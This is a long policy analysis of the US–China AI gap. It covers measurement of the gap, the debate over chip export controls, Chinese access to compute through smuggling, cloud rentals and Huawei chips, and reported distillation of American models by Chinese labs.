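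The disagreement was partly about how Moonshot had achieved K3's performance. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that distillation could not explain it, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution agreed. McGuire replied that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes in a similar style. Both sides may be right, since a company can copy some abilities and develop others. The question matters more for forecasts than for the current gap, because a developer that depends on copying can follow closely but will struggle to overtake, and it will fall back if the American companies stop the copying.

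Some of the coverage confused different abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in May, and that Moonshot released K3, a rival to the best American models, only ten weeks later. But Amodei's estimate was about the most dangerous hacking abilities, and K3 did badly at those. McGuire cited a six-month gap in hacking, which is at the bottom of Amodei's range, so K3's release did not refute Amodei's estimate.

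### Expectations in late 2026

The claims still differed in the autumn. In September Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap "narrow and fragile", according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Bloomberg Intelligence had reported 6% in June, so a further fall is plausible if the two figures are comparable. But a percentage difference in test scores can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores are rising.

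By late November, however, some coverage suggested that China might fall behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility that Chinese models would trail by up to nine months, and its headline attributed this to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other pressures. McGuire had already predicted in July that the American lead would grow within a year.

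A week later, EconoTimes reported a lag of only 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The two figures are compatible because the 93 days describe a model Moonshot had already released, on one index, while nine months is a possible future gap. A nine-month gap would only return China to the upper end of Lee's September 2024 estimate.

### Why one release changes opinions more than measurements

R1 reduced the gap on the ECI by about three months. Just before R1's release, China's best model, V3, was 4.2 to 7.0 months behind, and R1 cut this to 1.1 to 4.3 months. K3 had at most a similar effect. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was five to six months behind when it came out in May 2026, so by mid-July, about two months later, it trailed by roughly seven or eight. K3 reduced the gap to about five months.

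Among people who already measured the US lead in months, estimates fell by similar amounts. Lee's fell by three to six months after R1, and the figure in Interconnects fell by three or four months after K3. Fedasiuk's fell by at least four months, and probably more, from between six and eight months to a few weeks. Schmidt made the largest change, abandoning his estimate of a two- or three-year lead within six months. The measured gap shrank by eight or nine months in that time.

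One explanation, suggested by Schmidt's case, is that a person can repeat an old number for a year until some event makes them check it, while an index changes whenever a new model comes out. The person's correction then includes everything they missed, so anyone who attributed all of it to the latest release would overestimate how much that release had changed.

Timing adds to the effect, because reporters ask about the gap just after a Chinese release, when it is smallest, and rarely report its growth between releases.

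The most flattering results also tend to come out first. On the day K3 was released, people could see the 35 tests Moonshot chose to report and a public vote in which K3 beat every American model at designing web pages. The hacking assessment and a settled ECI score came later. Axios based its headline on the early results. Two weeks after the release, McGuire could cite the government testers.

A release can also disprove a general belief. Atalan described how, before R1, many people in Washington thought that American companies had a decisive advantage because they could afford far more computing power. SemiAnalysis said something similar about reaching the frontier before K3. Someone who gives up such a belief has reason to revise their forecast by more than the new model's test scores alone would justify. Brookings reported that K3 surprised many in Washington because the gap was so much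 smaller than they had thought. Axios argued that even if American laboratories pulled ahead again, China had shown that it could close the gap quickly. Axios's claim is about the future, but people often express such a claim as a smaller estimate of the present gap.

The choice of units exaggerates these changes. Chow writes that the lead shrank from years to months with R1 and "seemingly" from months to weeks with K3. Seven weeks is a little over a month and a half, so a small change in the estimate can change "months" to "weeks" in a headline.

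People who made estimates on a defined scale came close to the measurements. Before Epoch AI scored K3, scaling01 collected guesses about its ECI. Scaling01 guessed 156 to 157, another commentator guessed 157 to 158, and scaling01's followers expected 158 to 159. Epoch AI later scored it at 157.3. Epoch AI adjusts the scale over time, so the comparison is rough, but even the highest guess was less than two points too high, or about six weeks of American progress. In the same weeks, people who talked about "the gap" without defining it gave estimates ranging from a few weeks to eight months.

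## Did R1 show that export controls had failed or worked?

R1 could not settle whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been without them. It did refute one strong claim, that the controls would stop any Chinese company from building a model close to the best American ones. In early 2025 some commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or had even helped China by forcing its engineers to be efficient. Supporters of the controls variously replied that the rules had not yet had a proper test, that DeepSeek's shortage of chips proved they were working, or that they had never been meant to stop a single good model. These replies are not fully consistent with each other.

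### Did the controls fail?

The argument that export controls failed is that Washington withheld the best chips to hold back Chinese AI, but DeepSeek built a near-frontier model without them. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, wrote that R1 showed that AI development does not depend solely on the most powerful chips. Atalan, the data fellow at CSIS, wrote that R1 came "contrary to what export controls promised".

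DeepSeek's H800s computed as fast as H100s, so it did without the best chips only in a narrow sense. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls, though it warned that it is hard to tell from a finished model which chips trained it. It also calculated that DeepSeek's methods could reach the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips that a faulty rule had let through, and is only weak evidence about how a rule without that fault would work.

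A flawless rule probably wouldn't have stopped V3 either, though it would have made the model harder and more expensive to train. Lin and Heim at RAND argued that if the Commerce Department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which compute 6.7 times more slowly than the H100. By that ratio alone, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish V3 in the same two months, fewer than half of the 30,000 that SemiAnalysis believed it had. High-Flyer also owned 10,000 A100s from before the first rule. Running at 30% of their peak speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, they could have done V3's computation in about six weeks, though older chips with less memory would have needed a different design.

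This supports the view that R1 came too early to test the controls. In a newsletter article published days after the R1 news broke, Heim and Huang dated the first real restrictions to October 2023. They wrote that Chinese companies were still running data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, and that the controls would be tested when those data centres needed upgrading or expanding. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, made the same point about timing.

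A fixed limit also becomes stricter as technology improves. According to RAND, leading chip companies triple performance from one generation to the next. If the fastest chip that China can legally buy stays the same for two generations, the best chip's performance relative to it grows ninefold. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) put the time between generations at two to three years. On that schedule, little of the effect could have appeared by 14 months after the October 2023 revision.

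The trouble with this defence is that supporters of the controls can repeat it whenever a good Chinese model appears, by pointing to another loophole that has only just closed. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim listed failures from the H800 to the memory that Chinese firms stockpiled after a leak, and described the American response in every case as "too little, too late". If the government is usually late, critics can fairly judge the controls by how officials actually run them. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) found that DeepSeek still needed highly sophisticated chips and took advantage of gaps and lags in the rules. Both sides could accept that finding and still disagree about whether the next rule would be any better.

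By 2026 critics had a longer record to cite. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argued that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington steadily tightened the controls. This comparison exaggerates the change. It starts from the unusually large gap of early 2024, and most leading Chinese models since R1 have trailed by four to seven months on the ECI. But even the ECI figures show that tighter controls did not restore the earlier gap.

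### Did scarcity help China?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) argued that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress, a stronger claim than that they had failed. Its reasoning was that American companies with plenty of chips had little reason to use them efficiently, while Chinese engineors had to learn to do so, which would make them formidable once China could also produce leading chips. The piece made this argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being true, and those claims have held up well.

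Scarcity can make a laboratory more efficient and still leave it worse off. What a laboratory can achieve depends roughly on its computing power multiplied by how much it gets out of each operation. If export controls halve its computing power, scarcity has to double its efficiency for it to break even. Half is plausible for DeepSeek, since SemiAnalysis's estimate of its 50,000 chips implies about half the training speed of 50,000 H100s. At Amodei's guess of a fourfold improvement per year, doubling efficiency takes six months. On these figures, the controls backfired only if they put DeepSeek's engineers more than six months ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

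There is good evidence that scarce computing power affected what Chinese engineers worked on. John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that limits on computing "likely catalysed" some of DeepSeek's innovations, including its memory management. Carter Price and Brien Alkire at RAND also thought that American policy had pushed Chinese firms towards efficiency, although their colleagues Lin and Heim called the argument that the controls had backfired flawed. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them cheaply, relative to research elsewhere.

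Jin and colleagues also counted how often developers copied language-model software from public repositories to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per repository among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference was largest for events that restricted access to advanced computing. These are associations, and interest in language models was growing quickly in China for other reasons. The counts also track what developers work on and don't measure how fast they make progress.

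Liang's account counts against the idea that scarcity had given China a lead in efficiency. In July 2024, 21 months after the first controls, he told a Chinese publication that the best Chinese developers might need twice the computing power of the best foreign ones because their model designs and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently. The translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* shows that he was describing a gap in software techniques. That gap would have made any shortage of chips hurt more. Allen's CSIS study wrongly treated his estimate as the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s, and Heim and Huang wrongly presented it as a fourfold disadvantage in computing power.

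Allen's better arguments were that every leading laboratory was already trying to save computation because it saves money, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with fast, efficient computing before the controls existed. Lin and Heim added that if less computing power produced better innovation, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. This refutes only an extreme version of the argument that the controls backfired. Moderate scarcity might still help a company with tens of thousands of chips, which is enough to run serious experiments but too few to waste.

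DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could apply any they had not already discovered, and they had more chips to run them on. The Foundation for American Innovation compared DeepSeek's advance to Henry Ford finding a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol, which would make large oil reserves more valuable. Even if scarcity did speed up DeepSeek's research, it could give China only a temporary advantage.

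The other half of the backfire argument, about Chinese chips, is stronger. Nvidia's position, as a ChinaTalk interviewer put it to Amodei, is that every chip it cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei, the Chinese designer of the Ascend AI chips. A protected market gives Huawei money, customers and programmers who learn its software. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chips. He said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip industry by 2028.

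But China was trying to replace American chips long before 2022. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that the Chinese government is putting well over $150 billion into semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips in China, began making 7-nanometre chips, its most advanced at the time, in July 2021. Huawei had planned to sell a 7-nanometre AI chip, made by TSMC in Taiwan, in 2020 under a Chinese policy to remove foreign technology from government offices.

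The controls also kept China from getting the most advanced chipmaking tools. According to CSIS, the Dutch company ASML was about to ship its most advanced machines to China in early 2020, and SMIC has never received one. In early 2025 only about 20% of the Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) that SMIC made were fully functional, compared with about 41.5% of the dies Nvidia got from TSMC's comparable process in 2020. Much of Huawei's supply came from outside China. TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for companies secretly acting for Huawei, or about three million by RAND's count. This failure of enforcement gave Huawei chips that Chinese industry could not yet make in such numbers.

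Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking in 10 to 15 years, but he considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period for AI to fall between 2026 and 2030. Much of the disagreement about whether export controls backfire depends on this forecast. If AI soon becomes powerful enough to decide the balance of power between countries, slowing China for five years is worth a stronger Huawei in 2035. If AI develops more gradually, the controls deprive American companies of a large market and help create their future competitor.

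### Was DeepSeek short of chips?

Supporters who said the controls were already working relied heavily on Liang's remark, in the 2024 interview, that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The remark is credible evidence that the controls hurt DeepSeek, because he was not addressing American policymakers and he made it before his company's rise made the controls look weak. But he did not say how much they hurt, or what DeepSeek would have built with more chips.

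Other signs of scarcity in China need to be compared with shortages at American companies. Lim (2024), in *China’s AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*, described a shortage in China seven months before R1. After R1, DeepSeek's service repeatedly failed and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought it far more likely that the company had run out of computing capacity. American companies were short of chips too. OpenAI temporarily limited the use of its GPT-4.5 model because it lacked chips, and Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, said that he and Elon Musk had begged Nvidia's chief executive for more. A sudden rush of users would probably have caused outages at DeepSeek even without export controls.

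Amodei defended the controls but rejected this evidence. He wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than American AI companies, so its success was no surprise. He also did not think the controls were the main reason for its innovations. He argued that they were working because DeepSeek reportedly had a mixture of H800s, H20s and probably smuggled H100s. If the controls had no effect, he wrote, the company would have had only H100s.

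That is reasonable evidence that the controls made DeepSeek's chips worse. It is hard to square with the claim that DeepSeek was hardly more constrained than its American competitors, unless they were short of chips too. It also shows that a determined buyer could get around the rules. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes leaked minutes of a 2026 investor meeting in which Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

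Amodei's main argument was about larger numbers. He thought the controls had never aimed to keep tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. His case for keeping the controls had four steps:

1. Companies spend any savings from efficiency on making better models, so DeepSeek's methods would not reduce the number of chips needed at the frontier.
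2. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
3. American companies would certainly have those chips. China could not make competitive ones in time, so it would have to import them.
4. Only well-enforced controls could prevent that. With the chips, China would have equally powerful AI and might gain a military advantage by directing more of it to its armed forces. Without them, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a time, and might use AI to extend the lead.

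Later sales of AI chips support the first step. Even supporters of the controls doubted the third. Allen expected China to have millions of Ascend chips within a year or two, though much worse than Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek had reportedly found that an Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance for inference. If that is right, whether China "has millions of chips" depends on which chips are counted and whether they are meant for training or inference.

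In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei gave another reason for wanting a lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making its own systems safe, whereas two evenly matched countries would both feel unable to slow down. For this to work, the controls would have to create a lead large enough that American companies chose to spend some of it on safety.

### One good model or a whole economy

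Heim thought both the critics and many supporters were judging the controls by the wrong result. A country with few chips can still put enough of them into one training run to produce an excellent model, but it will struggle to train many models at once, run many experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users. He compared chips to production lines, since a factory with only a few can still make a flagship product, but not in large quantities. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies spend 60–80% of their computing power running models for users.

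In his May 2025 article, Heim put American computing capacity at roughly ten times China's, enough to run about ten times as many AI "workers". A chart in the article gives the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six, which is still a large advantage. Ball reached a similar conclusion in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025). He wrote that controls were always unlikely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a given test score, because knowledge spreads and small models can learn from large ones, and that the aim should be to deny China the computing power to use AI throughout its economy.

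This is the most convincing account of what chip controls can do, but it is a poor defence of the controls that existed in January 2025. Those rules still let Nvidia sell China the H20, whose fast memory makes it well suited to running models for users. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. In computing speed, which matters most for training, they equalled about 150,000 H100s. For inference limited by memory speed, they could do at least as much as a million H100s. The rules restricted training far more than the wide use of AI that Heim considered most important. Heim, Lin and Amodei all wanted to ban the H20.

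R1's open weights also complicate Heim's argument that a shortage of chips would prevent China from spreading its influence by offering AI services abroad. People abroad can run R1 on their own machines, so its spread does not depend on Chinese data centres, although DeepSeek loses the income from those users.

The number of users also matters less for some military purposes. Heim and Huang acknowledged that limits on computing could impede mass surveillance, which processes huge amounts of data, but would do less against applications with a single user. A small team using a strong model to plan a cyberattack may need only a modest number of chips. BIS has always given military reasons for its chip rules, so the rules could fail at part of their purpose even if the United States kept a large lead in total computing capacity.

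### China without the controls

Most of these arguments compare R1 with an outcome that nobody can observe. Critics compared it with what they thought the controls were supposed to achieve and concluded that China had done too well, while supporters compared it with what China would have done if it could buy any chip. Allen thought it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead in that case, because before the controls its leading companies spent nearly as much on data centres as American companies did, and its researchers published nearly as many highly cited papers as American researchers.

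The period before October 2022 gives some reason to doubt this. Apart from companies under earlier sanctions, such as Huawei, Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's best chips until then, yet they were well behind when ChatGPT came out that November. Liang said in 2024 that they had lacked confidence and knew too little about organising talented people for innovation. More chips would not quickly have fixed either problem. But Chinese companies took language models much more seriously after ChatGPT, and might have bought far more chips if the US had let them.

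Allen also argued that the controls helped American companies directly. Nvidia could sell every chip that TSMC made for it, so any chip sold to China would have left one fewer for customers elsewhere. His argument would hold for a complete ban, but the controls still let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in 2024. The H20 is also a large chip, and making a million of them used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to faster chips for American buyers. The controls mainly ensured that the chips China got that year were slow.

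Whether the controls worked also depends on their aim. R1 came close to the American frontier, but a policy meant to slow Chinese AI can succeed even if a Chinese company is only four months behind, as long as the company would have been level without the policy. R1 is no evidence about BIS's other aim, impairing the Chinese chip industry, because DeepSeek trained it on Nvidia's chips. If anything, DeepSeek's choice of H800s shows that Chinese chips were not yet good enough.

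Critics and supporters of the controls could both treat R1 as confirmation because each side had an explanation for any outcome. Critics took R1 as evidence that the controls did not work. If it had been a poor model, they would have said that the controls were costing American companies sales while China built its own chips. Supporters took R1 as proof of loopholes that the government should close, and would have taken a poor model as proof that the controls were working.

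Evidence should change someone's mind only to the extent that it was more likely under one view than the other. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the controls substantially slow China and that they don't, and would have put the chance of a model like R1 by January 2025 at 50% if they do and 60% if they don't. Seeing R1 should then raise their belief that the controls don't substantially slow China from 50% to only about 55%. People who had been certain that China would stay years behind had much more reason to change their minds. Ball wrote that some observers had expected China to stay that far behind.

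Many participants also had something to gain. Anthropic, which benefits if Chinese laboratories have fewer chips, has since warned that China could overtake America using American computing power. Nvidia wants to sell to China. Huawei profits from Nvidia's absence but has to persuade customers that its own chips are good enough, and Ren said that China could get round the controls through chip packaging and open-source design (Lim, 2025, *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*). Brookings discloses donations from Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with Chinese AI companies and with Chinese buyers for chips. Chinese state media, which celebrated DeepSeek and Huawei for breaking through the restrictions, benefit if Americans believe that the controls are futile.

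### What each side predicted

The table lists the main predictions from early 2025 and the evidence that would count against each, which makes the arguments easier to judge.

| View of the controls | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| They failed | Other Chinese companies will also find ways to train strong models on limited chips (Brookings) | Only DeepSeek manages it, or the gap keeps widening |
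| They backfired | China will inevitably make leading chips (Brookings, no date); 70% self-sufficiency by 2028 (Ren) | Chinese laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips whenever they can get them |
| They had not had a proper test | The American lead in hardware will become "clear and compounding" (Foundation for American Innovation); the gap in models could widen as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips spread (Ball) | The gap in models stays small although the gap in chips grows |
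| They were working | American companies' clusters will pull far ahead in the next generation (Amodei) | A Chinese company builds a comparable cluster |
| They matter mainly for total capacity | China will probably match American models in 2025, while the US keeps about ten times the computing power (Heim) | Chinese companies serve huge numbers of users without rationing |

The critics' forecasts are the hardest to test. Brookings gave no date by which China would make leading chips, and the term "strong models" is too vague to measure. Ren gave a date, but his 70% target covers the whole chip industry and could be met mostly with simple chips. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, told The Cipher Brief that the target might be achievable for older types of chip and packaging but was not credible for the advanced ones that AI needs.

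The supporters made more specific predictions, but these contradicted each other. Ball thought the gap between American and Chinese models could widen, while Heim expected it to close within the year. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also regards computing power as decisive, and it predicts that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028. No Chinese model matched the best American one on the ECI in 2025, so Heim was too optimistic about China. The AI Futures Project's range has been close so far.

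A small gap in 2026 therefore cannot show which side was right, because both Heim and people who thought the controls had failed expected one. How many chips Chinese companies have and what they can do with them are better tests. Heim and Huang said that if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips to train, the controls would significantly affect China's best models. Heim later estimated that replacing 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s would take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, along with more electricity and more complicated engineering. If total capacity matters most, Chinese companies should be able to release a strong model but struggle to serve everyone who wants it, as happened to Moonshot with K3 in July 2026.

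Allen's forecasts for Huawei are the most precise. His sources said that SMIC aimed to process 50,000 silicon wafers a month at 7 nanometres by the end of 2025. Each wafer holds about 80 Ascend dies, so SMIC could produce about four million a month if it made nothing else. If 20% of them worked, Huawei could make 400,000 910C chips a month, with two dies in each, before losses in packaging. Allen did not expect SMIC to devote all its capacity to Ascends, because Huawei also needed chips for phones and laptops. But even a quarter of that capacity would supply over a million 910Cs a year. If Huawei reached that level, Amodei's hope of keeping millions of chips out of China would depend on how much worse Huawei's chips were than Nvidia's.

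## What has happened to Chinese labs' access to computing power since R1?

Chinese companies gained a lot of computing power after R1. By early 2026, about half of their available computing power came from chips they had smuggled into China or rented abroad. Huawei also made more chips, but its expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured by computing speed. Chinese models therefore stayed close to American ones while the controls had gaps, and some developers trained them on chips that the controls were meant to keep from China. In November 2026 the United States restricted these rentals, and within days Tencent warned that its next model would take longer.

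### Where the chips came from

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies, roughly 14% of the world's stock.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
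| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion article by ChinaTalk instead estimated the computing power that China would need to train and serve its models, and also reached 2.8 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk acknowledged a good deal of guesswork and said that both estimates could be wrong. The unit also undervalues chips suited to inference, such as China's 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s. The AI Futures Project put China's share of the world's computing power at about 15%.

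Smuggling is hard to measure because successful smugglers leave few traces. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways. The first began with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this for allegations that might be false, then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of the trade becomes public. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sells. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the computing power inside China.

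Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the public total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company, though the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers as reaching China. The other case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that, according to Bloomberg, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. If either allegation proves exaggerated, the estimate will fall considerably.

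Amodei had predicted that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. At his assumed price of $20,000 per chip, 660,000 H100s would cost about $13 billion. That is well above his lower figure but far below the amount he thought China would need to compete at the frontier.

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 chips. A Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

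Tan mentions doubts about whether individual customers rented enough chips to matter, since 2,300 is orders of magnitude fewer than a new frontier model needs. But a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, together they were nearly three times as fast as the 2,048 H800s that trained V3, and Tencent's were about 18 times as fast. Frontier models needed more computing power by then, but a company could still do serious work with either cluster.

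ChinaTalk thought the distance would probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, but this is hard to reconcile with what Tan reports about Alibaba and ByteDance. The chips in a training run constantly exchange data with each other but need little contact with the customer's head office. A more serious limit is that a million chips scattered over many data centres cannot easily work on one model.

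### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

Allen had estimated that Huawei could make over a million Ascend 910Cs a year with a quarter of SMIC's planned capacity. This was reasonable as a number of chips: Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. But those 1.5 million will have only as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, while the 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to make will match 23 million. Huawei's total would be about 4% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations also arrived at 4%, assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026. It expected the share to fall to 2% in 2027 even if Huawei doubled its output again, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

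The bottleneck has also moved. SemiAnalysis calculated that less than half of SMIC's most advanced capacity would be enough to produce millions of Ascend dies a month. Huawei cannot turn all those dies into good AI chips without high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how Huawei copes:

- 750,000 chips use a slower and more common type of memory. Huawei sells them for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's text, where memory speed matters less.
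- 430,000 use Samsung memory that Huawei stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in during 2025.
- 80,000 use other smuggled high-bandwidth memory.
- 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

Only 16% of the chips have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's in computing power through 2028. This is some of the clearest evidence that a control worked, even though Chinese companies had months to stockpile before it took effect.

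Huawei's chips are also harder to train on. According to an earlier article by Epoch AI, the supply was spread over many developers and had a high defect rate, both of which make large training runs difficult. Software is another obstacle. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, found that a widely used program for running models offers only some of its Nvidia features on Ascends, and that these vary by version. Even so, Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese chips can compete with Nvidia's at inference, though many Chinese companies still push for Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

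### What DeepSeek said about its own shortage

DeepSeek took 15 months to follow R1 with its next major model, V4. Trying to use Huawei's Ascend chips may have caused part of the delay. According to Tom's Hardware, reports in August 2025 said that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on these chips for a planned model, R2, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

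DeepSeek's own papers are better evidence, because a company presenting a new model has little reason to exaggerate the model's weaknesses. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), which describes an intermediate model, says that the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models "due to fewer total training FLOPs", meaning that it was trained with less computation. The paper also says that the gap between closed and open models appeared to be widening.

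DeepSeek built V3.2 by continuing to train the base model V3.1-Terminus on about 946 billion tokens, 6% of the number it had used for V3. Reinforcement learning took over 10% as much computation as the pretraining, a higher proportion than for R1, whose extra training had used about 5% of V3's chip-hours.

The main technical change lowered the cost of processing long texts. A model normally compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. In V3.2, a small component that needs little computation first scores the earlier tokens, and the main model then uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one in 64. DeepSeek measured the savings on its actual service, which still ran on H800s, a chip that Nvidia had not been able to sell to China for two years.

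The paper also shows how a shortage of chips for inference can limit quality. On programming contest problems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used an average of 22,000 tokens and earned a rating of 2708. The standard V3.2 used 42,000 tokens and earned 2386. DeepSeek had restricted the length of its answers to save money and time. A variant that DeepSeek allowed to reason for longer earned 2701, but it needed 77,000 tokens, three and a half times as many as Gemini.

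DeepSeek returned to large-scale pretraining for V4 Pro, using more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as for V3. It also made inference more efficient again. According to SemiAnalysis, with a million tokens of text, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for earlier tokens.

Sources disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Tom's Hardware wrote that it used Huawei's Ascends. *DeepSeek V4*, an engineering newsletter, points out that DeepSeek's paper does not name the pretraining hardware and concludes that it was almost certainly Nvidia's. The South China Morning Post says that Huawei's contribution was adapting its machines for inference, and that the best Chinese models still depend on American chips for training. Nvidia is more likely. A Huawei-led team later reported completing V4's post-training, the final and much smaller stage,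 on Ascend 910Cs, which would hardly have been news if DeepSeek had already pretrained V4 on Ascends.

EqualOcean's *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* quotes analysts who thought V4 marked the end of China's reliance on foreign chips. But when DeepSeek announced the model, it warned that a shortage of high-end hardware limited how many requests V4 Pro could handle. It expected the shortage to ease in the second half of 2026, when more of Huawei's new Ascend 950s would arrive. V4 therefore made DeepSeek less dependent on Nvidia for serving users, but did not end the shortage.

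### How much could distillation explain?

If Chinese developers had fewer chips, they may have made up for some of the difference by learning from American models. In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain much more information than the token the teacher picks. Customers of a closed model usually get only the text, but they can send the model a huge number of questions, throw out the bad answers and train their own model to reproduce the rest. They can also ask the teacher to grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning.

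The technique works well. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek tried two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning raised its score on the AIME mathematics competition to 47%, while training it on R1's answers raised it to 72.6%. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trained a single model on their answers. That model scored only slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning removed the difference. Conditions were favourable in both cases because DeepSeek owned the teacher models and could see their full reasoning, whereas OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning from customers.

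Developers commonly distill their own models. The dispute is about distilling closed American models, whose terms of use forbid customers from using their outputs to build competing models. In late January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but it did not publish that evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions through intermediaries that hid the source of their requests.

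The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. That summer President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, he also said Moonshot had had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which are under export controls.

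DeepSeek's fullest reply came with the *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. V3's web data did contain OpenAI answers, but DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such material in the last part of pretraining. The reply covers only V3 and R1, so it does not answer the accusations of 2026.

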